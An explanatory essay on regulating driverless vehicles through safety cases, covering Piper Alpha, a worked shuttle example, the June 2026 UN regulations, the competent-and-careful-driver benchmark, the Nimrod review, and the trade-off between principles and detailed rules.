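On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover. Gas escaped through the cover and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a written procedure to prevent this, which required a permit for maintenance and prohibited starting equipment while a permit for it was open. But crews had got used to skipping steps, and government inspectors hadn't noticed.

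*The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (1990), led by the judge Lord Cullen, recommended that the operator of every offshore platform be required to submit a safety case showing that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them. It also recommended that regulations state objectives where possible, with optional guidance on how to meet them. Britain made offshore safety cases compulsory in 1992.

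Britain already required something similar of nuclear sites and large chemical plants before the inquiry. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence. Many of them only require the operator to make adequate arrangements for something, and inspectors judge the operator's safety case against published principles. American rules for rocket launches, in force since 2021, set a numerical limit on public risk but give the company some choice in how it shows that it meets the limit. A launch may expose the public to at most 0.0001 expected casualties, or an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches.

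These precedents are encouraging, but they come from industries where regulators oversee a few sites or launches and can keep the public at a distance. A robotaxi regulator has to assess thousands of cars whose software changes often, on streets that anyone may enter.

### A safety case for one turn

Suppose a driverless shuttle has to turn out of a side road onto a main road with no traffic lights. A small part of its safety case might look like this, with invented figures:

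| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle will collide with an approaching vehicle no more than once in a million turns. |
| Argument | The turn takes 6 seconds. The shuttle starts only if it detects no approaching vehicle within 120 metres, and a car would have to exceed 72 km/h to cover that distance in time. |
| Evidence | In 3,000 test approaches, the sensors detected every car at 120 metres. A survey of 10,000 cars on the main road found none above 72 km/h. |
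| Stated doubt | Every test used a car, so the result may not hold for motorcycles. A hedge may block the view in summer. |

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a miss give 95% confidence that the sensors miss fewer than one car in 1,000. Suppose also that a car is within 120 metres on one turn in ten, and that one driver in 100 fails to brake or swerve when the shuttle pulls out. The risk of a collision on any turn is then at most

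1/10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

This matches the claim, but nothing in the table supports the figure for drivers who fail to react. The calculation also treats sensor and driver mistakes as unrelated, although fog could cause both. An assessor who knows the subject would raise these objections.

The operator can check the case once the shuttle is in service. If the case is right, the shuttle pulls out in front of an approaching car no more than once in 10,000 turns, or once in 100 days at 100 turns a day. If other drivers have to brake hard for it five times in the first month, something in the case is almost certainly wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. The operator can then stop using that turn while it investigates, starting with the motorcycles and the hedge.

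For this to work without a rule about hedges, the regulator needs someone who will read the case critically and an operator who counts near misses and reports them.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

The largest attempt to apply this approach to driverless vehicles is a pair of regulations that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body, adopted on 24 June 2026. The drafting took roughly ten years, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), GlobalAutoRegs' summary of WP.29's records, describes the texts as relying more on company safety management, safety cases and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

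The draft global regulation's central requirement is that an automated driving system (ADS) must be free from unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This standard of conduct closely resembles the duty that Widen and Koopman proposed courts apply to a "computer driver", but a regulator applies it before the car goes on sale.

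The draft that governments put out for comment in early 2026, and later amended in places, sets out how a manufacturer must demonstrate this. First, the manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning its own procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until the last car leaves the road. According to comments by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' trade group, auditors check this system, which extends to suppliers and even to the qualifications of staff who run simulations.

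The manufacturer also writes a safety case for the driving system itself. This describes the system and its operational design domain (ODD), and sets out claims, arguments and evidence, much as in the shuttle example. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and cover ordinary driving, critical situations such as another car cutting in, and failures of the vehicle's equipment. The manufacturer has to deal with every "reasonably foreseeable" situation, but the draft set no minimum number of scenarios. An independent reviewer examines the case. The authorities also assess it and may run their own tests to confirm the results.

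The text still includes some lists, such as an annex describing the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and animals that a system may have to deal with. In May 2026, the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the session, some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the drafters postponed the question. This is an example of Hart's problem of the vehicle in the park, which the regulation is mostly written to avoid.

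### Which parts are still rules

Some requirements are worded like rules but depend heavily on judgement. Under the draft, the system "shall comply with traffic rules", and its driving "shall not cause collisions". The first requirement is stricter than the UN regulation on driver assistance, whose drafters conceded that full compliance with traffic law might not be achievable. The second depends on what counts as causing a collision. If a robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag and the driver behind runs into it, an engineer, an insurer and a judge could reasonably disagree about what caused the collision.

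Other requirements are rules in the full sense:

- After a collision, the vehicle must stay where it is unless a road safety agent directs it to move. This would have kept the Cruise car still in October 2023. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in some parts of the United States.
- The vehicle must carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant information. Amendments that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, proposed in May 2026 and revised before adoption, made images mandatory from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it.
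- The manufacturer must notify the authorities of critical occurrences promptly, report other serious events soon afterwards and file regular reports on wider trends.

The last duty depends on how the regulation defines a serious event. The draft's thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance objects that the first could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that the second could cover a minor sensor fault, since that can make a modern car undrivable. These are fair points about wasted effort. But thresholds like these would also not cover a Waymo car that drives into a closed freeway lane without hitting anyone, so the regular reports may be more useful than the urgent ones.

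The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) wants reports to include the miles driven with the system engaged, and to state whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain or was receiving remote assistance. With freeway mileage, outsiders could have worked out how often Waymo's cars entered closed lanes.

### When the regulations apply

WP.29 adopted the same requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including the European Union, Britain and Japan. If one of them approves a vehicle, the others that apply the regulation accept it without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China but doesn't provide for this mutual recognition, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains.

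Neither vote put the requirements into force immediately. The United Nations (2026) treaty notification, dated 30 July 2026, allows six months for objections. UN Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless at least 13 of the 62 parties (more than a fifth) object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a shorter wait of about a month.

The other regulation has less direct force. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the regulation into national law, and a party that finds it can't must explain why in writing. In the United States, "competent and careful" may not be objective enough for a federal safety standard, since it is much vaguer than the crash-test dummy description that an appeals court rejected in 1972.

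### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same benchmark. It requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads are safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The second aim matters because vehicles that drive as well as a careful person could still add to the danger, for instance by increasing traffic.

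To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" by itself. The Act defines legal travel as travel with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. This is more realistic than requiring full compliance with traffic rules, because no manufacturer can guarantee that its software will never misread a sign. The Act leaves the government to decide how low the risk must be, which could reasonably differ between stopping an inch over a line and passing a school bus.

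China helped write the UN text and is adding detail to it in its own rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reports that, at a January 2026 meeting, China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft but with additional and more detailed provisions. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that in June the industry ministry said its mandatory standards would set more specific technical requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems and strengthen user training to prevent misuse.

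More detailed standards should make approval decisions more consistent, at least for hazards the drafters thought of. Manufacturers may also find it easier to design for one national market than to guess how each authority will apply a general benchmark. But a detailed standard takes time to amend, and a company that has passed every listed test has less reason to look for other dangers.

### How good is a competent and careful driver?

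Suppose that over a certain distance average drivers cause 100 injuries, and that drivers who are sober, attentive and within the speed limit would cause 30. An autonomous fleet that causes 40 over the same distance is much safer than average drivers but less safe than careful ones, so whether it meets the benchmark depends on which group the manufacturer uses. These figures are invented because nobody has a reliable count of the injuries careful drivers cause.

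According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance on the UN regulations treats "competent and careful" as a general concept. It says the manufacturer should explain how it applies the concept and may combine several methods, none of which is presumed to be better than the others. The guidance divides the methods into those based on a reference driver and those based on behaviour.

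Under an earlier UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, the automated system must avoid any cut-in crash that a reference driver could have avoided. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that a car cutting in is a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Because these times are fixed, anyone can check part of the benchmark with simple arithmetic. At 72 km/h, for example, the reference driver covers 23 metres before the brakes come on.

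The method suits situations that depend on reaction time and braking. It helps little with cases like the police officer hidden behind a truck in May 2026, where a good driver's advantage was remembering the instruction. For such cases, a manufacturer would have to describe what careful people do and show that its cars do the same. An assessor can disagree with that description, and the regulation contains no number that would settle the disagreement.

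The Alliance thinks the human-driver benchmark lacks objective criteria and wants performance measures based on particular scenarios. Consumer Reports, which wants tougher regulation, also calls the benchmark insufficient unless regulators can measure it. Manufacturers want measurement so they know when they have done enough, while consumer advocates want it so they can prove when a manufacturer hasn't.

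### Marking one's own homework

The manufacturer writes the safety case, chooses most of the evidence and has an interest in concluding that the system is safe. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". This risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly steps in after something has gone wrong.

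The UN draft requires an independent review but doesn't require the reviewer to come from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who work separately from the development team. An internal reviewer can get the data more easily and may understand it better, while a robotaxi company may not tell outsiders everything, as Cruise's false report to federal investigators shows. But a company that has announced a launch date can pressure its own staff in ways that it can't pressure a regulator.

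External review only helps if the reviewers are competent. According to the Alliance, no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft proposes. The Alliance has an interest in less review before vehicles go on sale, so its claim warrants some caution, but it is plausible. Reviewers would have to understand the simulations, sensors, training data and statistics, and people with those skills can earn more at the companies they would be assessing.

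Trained systems could make the reviewer's work harder. The shuttle's safety case separated detecting a car from deciding whether to go, and tested detection on its own. An end-to-end system uses one network to turn camera images into driving decisions, so its safety case can't be divided this way. Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that such systems make it hard to see how a decision came about, reproduce it or find the cause of an accident. It proposed working out whether they need their own requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

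The Netherlands proposed a different response the same month. Companies would have an audited management system for AI, covering training data, testing and software changes, and regulators wouldn't need to reapprove each updated model. This would save a great deal of work but remove a chance to catch mistakes like Waymo's August 2025 update, which led its cars to drive past school buses. A regulator might have missed that fault too, but a review before release would have let someone outside the company ask how the cars handled school buses.

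A British paper of September 2026 found that UN Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Drafters can fix these gaps fairly easily, but until they do, an authority could approve a vehicle without clear instructions for checking everything the manufacturer promised.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also be long and official but nearly worthless. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. The danger had been in the design for decades.

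BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft not long before the crash. According to Haddon-Cave, it was full of errors and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Those involved generally assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. More than 40% of the hazards were still marked "open" when the company handed the work over. The military project team and an outside adviser, QinetiQ, failed to stop it.

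This is a serious warning for driverless cars. A company with a good record over 300 million miles could easily reason the same way and treat its next safety case as a formality. The Nimrod also had the independent review that critics of self-written safety cases recommend, but the reviewers shared the assumption that the aircraft was safe.

Some of the UN guidance can also lead auditors to check documents rather than practice. A draft summarised by GlobalAutoRegs requires authorities to verify that a company's safety policy covers five topics, including how it engages staff in a "culture of safety". An auditor can easily confirm that the policy has a paragraph on culture. It is much harder to find out whether the company listens to an engineer who reports a problem a week before launch, but doing so is more likely to prevent an accident.

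Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the main risks, and have people who operate the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. The "stated doubt" in the shuttle example serves a similar purpose, and a reviewer should probably be suspicious of a safety case that states no doubts.

### Comparing principles with detailed rules

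Detailed rules can fail in much the same way, since a company can also tick off a list of requirements without thinking. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, compares rules with principles for regulating the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. Specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which precautions work, but they cost more to enforce.

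They conclude that regulators should begin with principles, supervise companies closely while building up their own expertise, and probably move towards rules as knowledge improves. They assume that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are immature and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions fit a robotaxi's trained perception fairly well, but not its brakes, which engineers have understood for a century. A regulator can therefore sensibly set fixed limits for braking and ask the developer to argue that the perception is safe.

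The recommendation also depends on close supervision. A regulator that adopts principles because it lacks the staff to write rules will probably lack the staff to judge safety cases too. It would then give up the certainty of rules without gaining the benefits of principles.

### Accepting some failures

Complex trained systems will sometimes behave in ways their makers didn't intend, so a regulator could ask for less than proof that the system always does the right thing. One argument is that this misalignment is acceptable if its frequency and harm both stay within limits. The manufacturer would have to show that mistakes of any kind are rare and that the system is designed to keep the damage small when they happen, but it wouldn't have to list every possible mistake.

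Regulators need to limit both how often failures happen and how severe they are. At one failure per million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would average four failures a week. If they happen at 10 km/h and the car stops at once, most will be harmless. At 100 km/h, the car has 100 times the energy, and one of them may kill a road worker. A manufacturer can therefore meet the goal by reducing the number of mistakes, by slowing the car when it is uncertain, or by keeping it away from fast roads. Britain's standard of an "acceptably low risk" of a traffic offence already applies the limit on frequency.

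This approach, like the limit on total risk that Koopman and Widen propose, covers hazards that nobody has named. It also shares the weaknesses of crash statistics, which leave out mistakes that nobody notices and can hide harm to a small group such as road workers. Deaths in particular are too rare for a regulator to wait for.

Less serious events that tend to precede crashes could give an earlier warning. In October 2026, the European Commission presented tests of such indicators on American recordings of human driving, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. For distinguishing crashes from normal driving, a measure of the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and one of the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Guessing would score 0.5, while a score of 0.883 means the distance measure would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch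 of normal driving about 88% of the time.

This is a good result, but it comes from human drivers. Both measures also work only when another object is close. A robotaxi that drives into an empty closed lane would score as perfectly safe until workers appeared, so regulators would need to count broken traffic rules as well as near misses.

In-service monitoring also has to lead to action. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving shows that a regulator can act on a record of incidents without needing a crash or a numerical limit. The UN regulations set up the reporting, but each country decides how to respond to the reports. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the regulations as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

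### Why the demand for detail returns

Approval under a flexible test does not settle how a court will rule after a crash. If a motorcyclist hits the shuttle as it turns out of the side road, the operator's lawyers will have to explain why the authority accepted tests that used only cars. The uncertainty passes from the legislature to the authority and then to the court, where Kaplow's analysis suggests it will cost more to resolve each time it comes up.

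The European Union's new product liability directive could make vague safety requirements a bigger problem, because a court can presume a defect when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement. A claimant can use the car's log alone to prove that it broke a speed limit, but if the duty is to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person, the claimant has to prove most of the case before the presumption applies. If a court treated "shall not cause collisions" as a mandatory safety requirement, it might presume a defect after almost any crash that the vehicle caused. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to want both phrases clarified before anyone sues.

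The Alliance warns that safety cases, audit records and incident reports could create an unprecedented legal burden, because American claimants have a broad right to obtain documents. It asks the government to clarify how compliance or a breach would affect liability, and to stop claimants from using a company's internal safety analyses as admissions.

The most useful line in the shuttle's safety case is the admission that nobody tested it with motorcycles, but an injured motorcyclist's lawyer would read that line to the jury. A cautious legal department might therefore delete it. Protecting such admissions from use in court would encourage honesty, but it would also make it harder for injured people to prove what a company knew. A partial answer is to require companies to attach a remedy and a deadline to every doubt they record, so that a company that follows its plan can show the court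 that it acted on the doubt.

Meanwhile, the detail is returning through guidance. The UN drafters are preparing a document that sets out the regulations in a table, with explanations and examples beside the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it is meant to help with interpretation "without introducing new obligations". Proposed additions refer readers to technical standards on measuring driving performance and recording data. None of this would bind a manufacturer directly. But a company that ignores an official example will have to explain why to the authority, and perhaps later to a judge, so the example may work much like a rule.

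Liability isn't the only cause, because the guidance is also meant to make authorities in different countries apply the regulations consistently so that they can accept each other's approvals. The published records contain no evidence that fear of lawsuits prompted the document. The Alliance's comments are better evidence on that point, but they represent only one industry in one unusually litigious country.

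The drafters are also considering new requirements in response to experience. One British paper from October 2026 suggests that they may need provisions for how a vehicle behaves when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout. NHTSA, which isn't bound by the UN text, has begun work on its own voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include work zones, emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The agency is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

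WP.29 may adopt its guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 should have been in force for about two months by then, so the first manufacturers to apply may have to base their safety cases on draft guidance. Even if adopted as drafted, the guidance would let manufacturers choose how to measure a competent and careful driver, which is the point both sides most want settled.
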